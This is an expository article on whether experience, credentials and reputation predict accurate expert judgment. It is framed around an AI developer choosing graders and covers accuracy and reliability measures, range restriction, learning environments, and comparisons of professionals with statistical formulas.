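# When experience and credentials predict accurate expert judgment

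## What experience, credentials and accuracy mean

Expert judgment is the assessment of a difficult matter by a person with special training or practice in it, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a mark on a piece of technical work. Organisations that need such judgments usually have to choose the experts before seeing how well they judge. Suppose an AI developer wants twenty graders for long technical answers from its model. A grader is anyone who judges the quality or correctness of a piece of work. Two hundred people apply, all with doctorates in relevant subjects. The answers run to several pages, and the developer needs graders largely because there is no answer key.

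The CVs show the developer each applicant's years in the profession, degrees, licences, publications and past employers. All 200 applicants have a doctorate, so it can't help predict whose verdicts will be right, but the other facts might. The developer would most like to find an elite grader, someone whose measured accuracy is well above that of others with similar credentials. Under that definition, credentials alone can't identify one.

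Researchers have studied the question through theory, comparisons of professionals with formulas, clinical records, and tests with known answers. They have also studied practice, hiring, and judges who unknowingly see the same case twice. The newest studies examine experts who grade AI outputs, the setting in which the developer's problem arises.

### Why hiring starts from the CV

An employer can read a CV before the applicant has done any work for them, and can check most of it with a few phone calls. A bad hire is probably also easier to defend if the person has a doctorate.

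The size of the market has the same effect. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI companies, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. According to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026), an AI interviews applicants in their field, and then Mercor's staff review them. Contractors grade an AI's attempts at tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief, using a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer should contain. In January the company said it paid experts about $2 million a day. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

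Research teams recruit in much the same way when they build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, drew on more than 1,000 experts for its 1,346 professional tasks. About 61 per cent of them have ties to leading Chinese universities, all have at least three years of practical experience, and together they hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. For *ProfBench* (2025), a vendor recruited people with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent work experience. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video post-production, screened about 50 candidates and took 20. The most common reasons for rejection included too few years of relevant production work and thin or unverifiable portfolios.

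Official guidance follows the same pattern. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced AI models can follow to meet their legal duties in the EU. Its indicative qualifications for people who run safety evaluations of those models are a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having designed an established evaluation method; or three years of work in a directly relevant field. Designing an evaluation method concerns the task itself, but none of these qualifications measures how often the person was right.

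All three benchmark teams tested their recruits as well as checking their credentials. *Xpertbench* candidates took an exam in their subject and then did a trial task, which at least one senior annotator reviewed. *ProfBench* checked subject knowledge, attention to detail and the ability to work under ambiguity, and *AgenticVBench* used a calibration exercise. But a senior annotator's review is good evidence of a recruit's accuracy only if the senior annotator is accurate, which also has to be established.

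### Years, cases, degrees and reputation

People, including scholars, tend to treat experience and qualifications as a single thing that senior people have more of. Hoffman, who studies expertise, defines an expert as someone who is highly regarded by peers, whose judgments are "uncommonly accurate and reliable", and who has special skills or knowledge from extensive experience. This definition works as a description of an ideal, but it is an awkward starting point for research. If people must have all three properties to count as experts, studying experts can't show whether the properties usually occur together.

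Experience can mean years in a profession or the number of cases handled, and someone with more years may have handled fewer cases. A pathologist who has read 500 slides a year for twenty years has seen 10,000, half as many as a colleague who has read 4,000 a year for five years. A count of years also depends on when it starts. *ProfBench* reports that its annotators averaged 5.24 years of experience after their highest degree, which presumably excludes work such as a decade in industry before a late doctorate.

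A credential is a formal or social mark of competence, and credentials differ in what they are based on. A degree records that someone once met a university's standard, perhaps long ago and mostly on tasks other than grading. A licence is legal permission to practise. It sets a minimum standard but doesn't distinguish among the people who meet it. Board certification usually adds a specialist examination, which some boards make their members repeat. Job titles depend partly on what the employer needed at the time. Reputation consists of other people's opinions, which may be based on the same CV.

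Researchers can measure experience, credentials and reputation separately, then test whether each is associated with accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, collected data from 123 life-science experts at six workshops. They recorded each person's years of relevant experience, number of professional publications, and highest relevant qualification on a scale from 0 (no tertiary education) to 7 (a relevant PhD). They measured reputation by asking the other participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how well each person would do on test questions, and averaging the ratings. On these scales, someone who has just finished a relevant PhD gets 7 for qualifications and 0 for years of experience, while a practitioner with an ordinary relevant degree and three decades in the field gets 3 and 30.

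### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is how closely a judgment matches the facts. Measuring it requires a gold standard, an independent and trusted record of the right answer. The accuracy of a numerical estimate is some measure of its distance from the true value, while the accuracy of pass-or-fail verdicts can be the share that were right.

The developer with 200 applicants lacks a gold standard because of the nature of the work. *Xpertbench* contrasts examination questions, which have a single correct answer, with professional tasks, in which the expert has to deal with ambiguity and conflicting constraints. Instead of an answer key, it uses rubrics, most with 15 to 40 checkpoints that an answer either satisfies or fails. This makes the grading more uniform, but it still depends on expert judgment because experts choose the checkpoints and weight each one from 1 to 10.

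Reliability is a separate property, which *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2013) defines as the extent to which results can be replicated. For graders, this can mean consistency, where one person gives the same case the same judgment on separate occasions, or agreement, where different people give the same case the same judgment.

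A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Suppose an answer deserves 50 marks out of 100. One grader gives it 70, and 70 again a month later, which is perfectly consistent but 20 marks too high both times. Another gives it 40 and then 60, which is inconsistent but averages 50. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use the example of an astrologer, who may reason consistently and even eloquently about the planets with no link to performance.

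Inconsistency limits how accurate a judge can be. If a grader passes or fails ten answers, then grades them again and reverses three verdicts, at least three of the twenty verdicts were wrong, so accuracy over the two rounds cannot exceed 85 per cent. Consistency does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a grader who repeats all ten verdicts may have been wrong about every answer both times.

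### Putting numbers on a grader

Most studies of whether experience or credentials predict accuracy report a *correlation*, a number from −1 to +1 for how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. Zero means no straight-line relation. For example, five graders with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years in the profession might mark the same twenty answers and get 12, 11, 15, 13 and 14 right. The averages are 6 years and 13 right. Multiplying each grader's difference from the average years by their difference from the average score, then adding the products, gives 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 12. The squared differences add up to 40 for years and 10 for scores. The correlation is 12 divided by the square root of 40 × 10, or 12/20 = 0.6.

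In seven of the ten possible pairs of these five graders, the one with more years of experience also has the higher score. Choosing by years would therefore beat a coin toss, but it would miss the best grader, who has six years. This only illustrates the arithmetic, since five people are far too few to support any conclusion. The correlation between a quantity known at selection and later performance is called the predictive validity of that quantity.

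*Sensitivity and specificity.* The percentage of correct verdicts can mislead when most of the work being judged is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error. A careful grader flags 16 of those 20 (a sensitivity of 80 per cent) and passes 68 of the 80 sound ones (a specificity of 85 per cent), so 84 of the 100 verdicts are right. A grader who passes everything unread still gets 80 right, with a sensitivity of zero.

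A grader can also raise one figure and lower the other without becoming any more or less skilled. If the careful grader starts flagging every answer that seems even slightly doubtful, they might catch 19 of the 20 errors but pass only 50 of the 80 sound answers. *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts*, which deals with crop disease, also treats the choice of threshold as a balance between two linked quantities. This trade-off makes graders harder to compare, because two people with equal skill but different thresholds will have different sensitivities.

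*The area under the ROC curve.* One way round this is to ask for a degree of suspicion instead of a verdict. A grader might score seven answers from 0 to 10, giving the three flawed ones 9, 6 and 4, and the four sound ones 7, 3, 2 and 1. If every answer scoring 4 or more is flagged, the grader catches all three errors and wrongly flags one sound answer. If the threshold is 8, the grader catches one error and wrongly flags none of the sound answers. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives the area under the curve as 0.5 for a test that carries no information and 1 for a perfect test.

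The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen flawed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. *Greedy feature selection for glycan chromatography data with the generalized Dirichlet distribution* credits this interpretation to Fawcett. The seven answers make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one flawed and one sound answer. The flawed answer with a 9 scores higher than all four sound ones, and the other two flawed answers each score higher than three, so the area is 10/12, or about 0.83.

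When graders give marks instead of verdicts, the usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, where variance is a measure of spread. The variance of interest comes from real differences between the answers, and the rest is error. If error makes up at least half of the total variance, the coefficient is 0.5 or less and reliability is poor. Values above 0.8 or 0.9 often count as good or excellent, though the value needed depends on the use.

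Two graders mark the same three answers, the first giving 4, 6 and 8 and the second 6, 8 and 10. They rank the answers identically, and the ordinary correlation between their marks is 1, but the second grader is always two marks more generous. The variance between answers is 4 and the variance from the graders' different standards is 2, so the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Another version of the coefficient, which statisticians call "consistency" (in a different sense from the one above), leaves out constant differences between graders and equals 1 here. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when they differ. The second grader's generosity doesn't matter to a developer who only needs a ranking, but it does matter to one who fails every answer below 7.

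The coefficient also depends on how much the answers being graded differ from one another. If the variance between answers is 16 and the variance from random error is 4, the coefficient is 16/20, or 0.8. If the same graders, working just as carefully, grade more similar answers with a variance of only 4 between them, the coefficient drops to 4/8, or 0.5.

### Range restriction

Correlations similarly weaken when researchers study only people who vary little on a trait, an effect called range restriction. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* explains it using the selection of medical students. Applicants have already selected themselves from a wider population. Those whom a school accepts then have higher average scores than the applicants as a whole, and their scores are closer together.

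The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people it let in. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Burt and states that many studies still make this mistake.

If prestige doesn't predict accuracy among experts, that isn't evidence that a layperson could do their job. Suppose people are asked to judge whether chemistry answers are flawed, and half of the answers are. People who know no chemistry would be right about 50 per cent of the time by guessing. Suppose also that people with chemistry doctorates are right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and that where they fall in that range is unrelated to the prestige of their universities. A study of the doctorate holders alone would correctly find no correlation between prestige and accuracy, even though the least accurate of them would be about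 20 points ahead of the guessers.

Range restriction may have weakened the link between qualifications and reputation in some of the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran. In two of the six, participants' ratings of one another barely correlated with qualifications (0.06 and 0.02). Burgman and colleagues explain this by noting that everyone present had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so nobody could use qualifications to tell people apart. That explanation does not cover two other workshops where the correlations were also low (0.20 and 0.07). Range restriction is therefore a possible reason for a weak correlation, but it needs to be checked in each case.

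The caution applies to nearly all research on experts, because the research is on people who already have the degree, the licence or the job. How much it matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to drop the doctorate requirement needs to know how people without doctorates would do. A correlation among doctorate holders can't settle that, although a correction formula can sometimes estimate the correlation for a wider pool. For a developer choosing among 200 applicants who all have doctorates, the weak correlation within that group is the relevant one, but it should be calculated from all 200. Hiring twenty by CV and scoring only those twenty would narrow the range of qualifications again.

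## The theory of when practice teaches accurate judgment

Twenty years in a profession should count in an applicant's favour only if practice in that profession teaches people to judge more accurately. Psychologists long disagreed about how often it does. Gary Klein, whose school is called naturalistic decision making, studied firefighters and other professionals at work and admired their quick judgments. Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which even trained statisticians made intuitive judgments that were wrong. His school is called "heuristics and biases", after the mental short cuts (heuristics) that its members blame for many errors.

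Kahneman's doubts about expert judgment began in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive validity, but he went on feeling just as sure.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree. After several years of joint work, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most things, including when experience produces skill and when it mainly produces overconfidence.

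### Intuition as recognition

The theory starts from chess. Grandmasters quickly identify the most promising moves, which mediocre players often never consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight. Larrick and Feiler describe the supporting experiment, in which players looked briefly at a board and then recalled it. Masters recalled positions from real games better than novices did, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Years of play had taught them chess positions but had not improved their general memory.

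Simon generalized from such work, defining intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders choose what to do under time pressure. Most commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander would recognise the type of situation, think of a plausible action and imagine carrying it out in that building. If the imagined action worked, the commander ordered it. Otherwise the commander adjusted it, and moved on to the next most plausible action only if no easy adjustment would work. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

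Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

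The nurses are better evidence of accuracy than the commanders. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by asking colleagues, so a fire captain counts as an expert if others say that a fire would have spread less had he been there. This standard measures reputation, even if colleagues base their opinions on fires they saw. A nurse's suspicion of infection can be checked with a blood test, which doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the nurse. But Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses suspected infection in healthy babies, so the example illustrates sensitivity and leaves specificity unknown.

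If skilled intuition is recognition, it depends on cues that can be recognised, so Kahneman and Klein make valid cues in the environment a condition for it. They call an environment "high-validity" when observable cues are stably related to outcomes. For example, a building that is about to collapse very probably shows some sign of it. By contrast, public information about a company is unlikely to help predict how its shares will do, because the price would already reflect anything useful. An environment can be highly valid even if outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where good players make better bets but still lose many hands.

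People also need enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get this practice because they give a probability of rain, find out within a day whether it rained, and do this for years. An experienced firefighter may not have had such practice with fires in skyscrapers whose structural heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged, because few firefighters have seen one.

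People can also learn from cases other than their own. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn the results of thousands of past studies before they practise on patients. A degree can therefore be evidence of accurate judgment, but only if the knowledge behind it is sound, and doctors passed down unsound practices such as bloodletting for centuries.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

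Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He believed that the tongue showed the disease early, so he felt patients' tongues, one after another, without washing his hands. The patients he picked out developed typhoid because he was infecting them, so every case seemed to confirm his skill.

Robin Hogarth used this story, which he took from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, where feedback is missing, poor or misleading. In a *kind* one, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it links each outcome to the judgment it bears on. The physician got plenty of prompt feedback, so speed and quantity aren't enough.

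Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by separating the setting where someone learns from the target setting where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only through random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, for example because cases are missing from the learning setting or the population has since changed.

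Admissions decisions have the missing-cases problem. Suppose a tutor interviews 400 applicants a year and admits 100, of whom 90 do well. The tutor concludes that the interview works, without knowing how the 300 rejected applicants would have done. If 270 of them would also have done well, the interview is worthless, because the success rate is 90% in both groups, but if only 60 would have, it is very useful. Even after thirty years and 3,000 admitted students, the tutor can't tell which is true, because the tutor never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

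Selection can also change the people selected. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* notes that chosen athletes receive coaching, funding and starts, while those left out often lose the chance to prove the selectors wrong. The chosen athletes would therefore probably pull ahead even if a coach had picked them at random.

How much an employer can infer from years of experience depends on the type of error in the cases a person learned from. More cases bring the person closer to the truth when the error is random, but Hogarth and colleagues warn that they may not help when those cases differ systematically from the ones the person must judge. Environments with this mismatch are called wicked, and those without it are called kind. A kind environment can still be hard to predict, and if random error is large enough, people in one may predict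 less well than people in some wicked environments.

### Which professions show skill

These conditions help explain an old disagreement among researchers about how good experts are. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, observed that decision researchers, who thought poorly of experts, had mostly studied fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology. Cognitive scientists, who thought well of experts, had mostly studied static subjects such as physics. He argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied.

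His review found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. All of the second group have credentials or senior posts, and several have long formal training. He looked for the difference in their tasks:

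| Tasks where experts tend to do well | Tasks where experts tend to do poorly |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | The thing judged changes |
| Decisions about objects | Decisions about behaviour |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
| Problem can be broken into parts | Problem can't be broken into parts |
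| Experts agree about what they see | Experts disagree about what they see |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists of professions because they showed skill at some tasks and little at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, make the same point about musicians, who may play well from memory but sight-read or improvise badly.

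How a task is worded can change which column of the table it belongs in. According to Larrick and Feiler, financial analysts can value a company quite well but can't reliably predict changes in its share price. An employer who hires "a finance expert" hasn't specified which of these tasks the expert will do.

Even when validity is high, experts may not differ in skill. Any American football team's scouts would assess college players better than a group of novices would, but the teams have all invested so heavily in scouting that none consistently beats the others. A developer that wants elite graders therefore needs a task on which qualified people still differ in skill.

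### Confidence

Kahneman and Klein argue that experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. People tend to be more confident when the available information is consistent, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make them very sure. When people say they are 90 per cent confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

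The exceptions fit the theory. When weather forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. Klein's experts also seemed less prone to overconfidence. Structural engineers, for instance, tend to refuse questions outside their area, perhaps because their errors have direct consequences. Confidence may therefore be informative in a profession with good feedback, but in a profession without it, a candidate's confidence in an interview is probably a poor guide to their judgment.

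### Can validity be judged in advance?

Kahneman and Klein use long-term political forecasting as an example of an environment with almost no validity. Their evidence is a project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, after waiting nearly twenty years for events to happen. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, says participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate three possible outcomes of an event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. In long-term forecasts, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler are slightly more favorable, calling political pundits "only marginally better than novices".

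Kahneman and Klein infer from this failure that the environment is at fault and that the task is "simply impossible". The inference is circular if low validity is then used to explain why the experts failed. They also argue separately that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that might have been female, and that nobody could have forecast the twentieth century that would have followed. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a whole century, but a weaker reason to doubt a ten-year forecast about a particular border.

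Experts can judge poorly even when their environment offers valid cues, as happened in baseball. Scouts and managers had ample opportunity to learn, yet they gave too much weight to a player's appearance and missed variables that mattered. Teams overvalued running speed relative to patience and power in hitting until statistical analysis changed their minds. Anyone who had inferred the environment's validity from the scouts' results would have underestimated it. Defenders of the theory could attribute the scouts' errors to poor feedback, but if they treat every failure as proof of poor feedback, no result could count against the theory.

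Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring predictability without using the experts. They fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the available cues, and treat its accuracy as an estimate of how predictable the task is. A good fit shows that there was something to learn, but a poor fit is weaker evidence that there wasn't, because experts may use cues that nobody recorded. The method also needs known outcomes, which the developer in the opening example doesn't have.

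Another way is to set the structure of the task beforehand. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* reports a controlled experiment based on the prediction that experts would outperform novices most on moderately structured problems and least at both extremes. On a complex, moderately ill-structured problem, experts used fewer but more diagnostic pieces of information and judged more accurately. They were also more confident, which their accuracy justified in this case. The prediction implies that more structure does not always increase experts' advantage, because novices can also do a task that is easy enough.

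An employer can fill in some rows of Shanteau's table before measuring anyone's performance, such as whether a task repeats and whether feedback arrives. Agreement among experts and the existence of decision aids are less useful for predicting performance, since both may result from a field's success. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, add that some fields show little competence partly because their outcomes are hard to measure. This deprives professionals of feedback and also makes any skill they do have harder for researchers to see.

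Tetlock's later work suggests that the near-zero validity Kahneman and Klein (2009) assigned to long-term political forecasting holds for only some of its questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

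### Taking skill to a new task

Grading AI work is a new task for almost everyone who does it, so their accuracy depends heavily on whether skill from earlier work transfers. Larrick and Feiler report little transfer between domains. Hogarth and colleagues connect their framework to Edward Thorndike's 1903 theory that learning transfers to the extent that two situations share identical elements. On that view, an employer should compare the cases an applicant learned from with the cases they will grade, and the name of the profession is only a rough guide to either.

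A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", who had proven records of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It also found that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. One possible reason is that superforecasters had built their records on slower-moving questions, which were poor preparation for forecasting AI, though other explanations also fit.

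Employers can also make the learning setting kinder. Hogarth and colleagues, discussing remedies, cite experiments in which people watched simulated outcomes of a random process one after another and then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Graders could similarly practice on AI outputs with known faults and be shown those faults after judging each output.

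### A grader of proofs and a grader of strategy memos

When a mathematician checks a proof written by an AI, the proof stays the same while she reads it and divides into steps, each of which either follows or doesn't. She has had feedback since her first problem sets, from teachers, from colleagues who found gaps in her arguments, and from counterexamples to things she thought she had proved. This feedback was sometimes slow, because an error in a published paper can go unnoticed for years. Software that checks formal proofs gives quicker and clearer feedback, once somebody has translated the argument into a language it can process.

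Her weak point is that she learned on proofs written by humans. A clear and fluent proof from a student may be a fair sign that the student understood the argument. An AI can write just as fluently when a step is false, so she may read less carefully where the error is. This is a mismatch between the learning and target settings, but it can probably be corrected, because someone can show her the step she missed.

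A former management consultant who grades strategy memos has learned under different conditions. Suppose he once advised a client to enter a new market. The result took several years to arrive and also depended on the economy and how well the client carried out the plan. Nobody learned what would have happened under the plan the client rejected. The plan it adopted also got the money and the best managers, much like the chosen athletes.

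The consultant did get quick feedback on whether clients liked the memo. Twenty years of that could make him an excellent judge of whether a memo will persuade a board. It would teach him much less about whether the advice is right, and he might have trouble telling the two apart.

The consultant can still learn some parts of his job, such as checking whether the costs add up, whether a market estimate matches its source and whether the plan ignores an obvious competitor. Forecasts are harder, and in many memos they are too vague for any later event to settle. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked at old long-range forecasts, it found that they were often too imprecise to score. A developer could ask the consultant to judge the checkable parts and the forecasts separately, and trust his judgment of the checkable parts more.

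Both graders built their skill largely by producing work, and now have to judge someone else's, which is sometimes easier. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find alone, but could recognise as sound when led through them. In a word puzzle they also cite, few people quickly find a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, but everyone accepts *sky* on hearing it.

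The answers in these examples are correct, but a grader also has to reject wrong answers that look right. People are poor at that even when checking is trivial. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. About half of the students at leading American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones. They could all do the sum, but many didn't check. An AI writing a memo leads the reader through its reasoning as a grandmaster might, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

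Experts may also need to gather evidence in their own way. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of its visible features, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, the least experienced group, did better when they read the list before the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when the photograph came after it. If the same holds for grading, a checklist or an AI-written summary could help a junior grader and hinder a senior one, so a developer would need to test it with both.

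## Comparisons of professionals with statistical formulas

A checklist becomes a formula when someone decides in advance how its items combine into a conclusion. Researchers have compared such formulas with professionals since the 1920s by giving both the same facts about a set of cases and scoring their predictions against what happened. The formula may be a simple count or a weighted sum fitted to past cases, as long as it treats every case the same way. Psychologists call this *mechanical* combination of the facts, and usually call it *clinical* or *holistic* when professionals combine the facts in their heads or discuss them in a meeting. A clerk can apply a formula, so professionals ought to do better if years of practice have taught them how the facts fit together.

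In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl trace such comparisons to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. For each parolee, Burgess recorded 21 facts, such as age, crime and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

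In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of professionals with statistical formulas. In every one, the formula was at least as accurate as the professionals. The book alarmed many clinicians and prompted many new studies.

### Four decades of comparisons

Grove and Meehl (1996) summarised 136 studies on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was at least roughly as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the professionals and 64 favoured neither. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate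 on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and professionals in 6 to 16 per cent.

Nearly half of the studies were therefore ties, in which the professionals did as well as the formula. But in most of the studies the professionals had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl looked for something that the eight exceptions had in common, such as a subject or a type of professional, and found nothing. They attributed those results to chance and the professionals' extra information.

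The judges' experience with the task ranged from none to many years, and their education ranged from (probably) high school to a medical subspecialty. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how accurate they were relative to the formula. This test is indirect, because experience varies mostly between studies and specialists may face harder cases. Comparing the judges with a formula that predicts the same cases partly accounts for this.

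Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, did a similar analysis for hiring and university admissions, with 25 samples from 17 studies. The figures are correlations between the prediction and the later outcome:

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
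| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts predicted less accurately than the formula even though they knew the jobs and organisations concerned. The size of the formula's advantage is less certain. A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts a little worse in the next group, and when Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Job performance was also measured by supervisors' ratings, which are judgments and may be wrong.

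### The lens model equation

These tallies show that professionals are often less accurate than their information would allow, but not why. To find out, researchers use an equation based on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, in which a judge sees the outcome only through a set of cues.

The researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the true outcomes. The other predicts the judge's own judgments, and so describes the weights that the judge seems to give each cue. Four quantities follow:

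- *Re* is the correlation between the true outcomes and the sum fitted to them. It measures how predictable the task is from these cues.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the judge's actual judgments and the sum fitted to them. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a single set of weights.
- *G* is the correlation between the two sums. It measures how well the judge's weights match the ones that work.
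- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something valid that the sums miss, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that nobody recorded.

The judge's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between judgments and outcomes:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

A grader with G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.50. If the grader applied the same weights every time with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.63, even though the grader had learned nothing new. If the grader instead learned the perfect weights but applied them as inconsistently as before, G would be 1 and accuracy would rise only to 1 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56.

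Replacing judges with the weighted sum that describes them makes Rs equal to 1, so the sum has an accuracy of G × Re. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It also loses whatever the judge knew that the sum does not contain, which is the term containing C in the equation. For the grader above, the sum is more accurate only when C is below about 0.29.

Rs differs slightly from consistency. A judge who always treats a rare combination of cues in the same special way is perfectly consistent but departs from any simple sum, and so has an Rs below 1. In practice the two are often close. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) cites ten years of research in which simple sums predicted the judgments of many kinds of judges about as well as the judges' reliability allowed.

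### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg tested bootstrapping on data Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, who varied in training and experience, saw only each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. They rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Many specialists believed the scores had to be read as a pattern, which should have put a simple sum at a disadvantage.

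For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's accuracy was 0.28, and the typical model's was 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons, so their advantage did not come only from fitting old cases closely.

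The terms of the equation explain the result. On average, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The psychologists did see something in the scores that a simple sum missed, as specialists believed, but this added less accuracy than their inconsistency took away. The task was hard for everyone, since even the best possible weighted sum of the scores reached a correlation of only 0.46.

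Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The experimenters built the true rule from combinations of these cues. After long training, one participant reached an accuracy of 0.84. A weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89, even though the true rule was not a weighted sum.

For anyone hiring people for their judgment, the differences between the psychologists matter more than the small average gain from modelling them. The most accurate psychologist scored 0.39 and the least accurate 0.14. With 861 patients, chance would typically shift each score by only about 0.03, so most of that spread is probably real. A formula that modelled the least accurate psychologist did little better, scoring 0.16.

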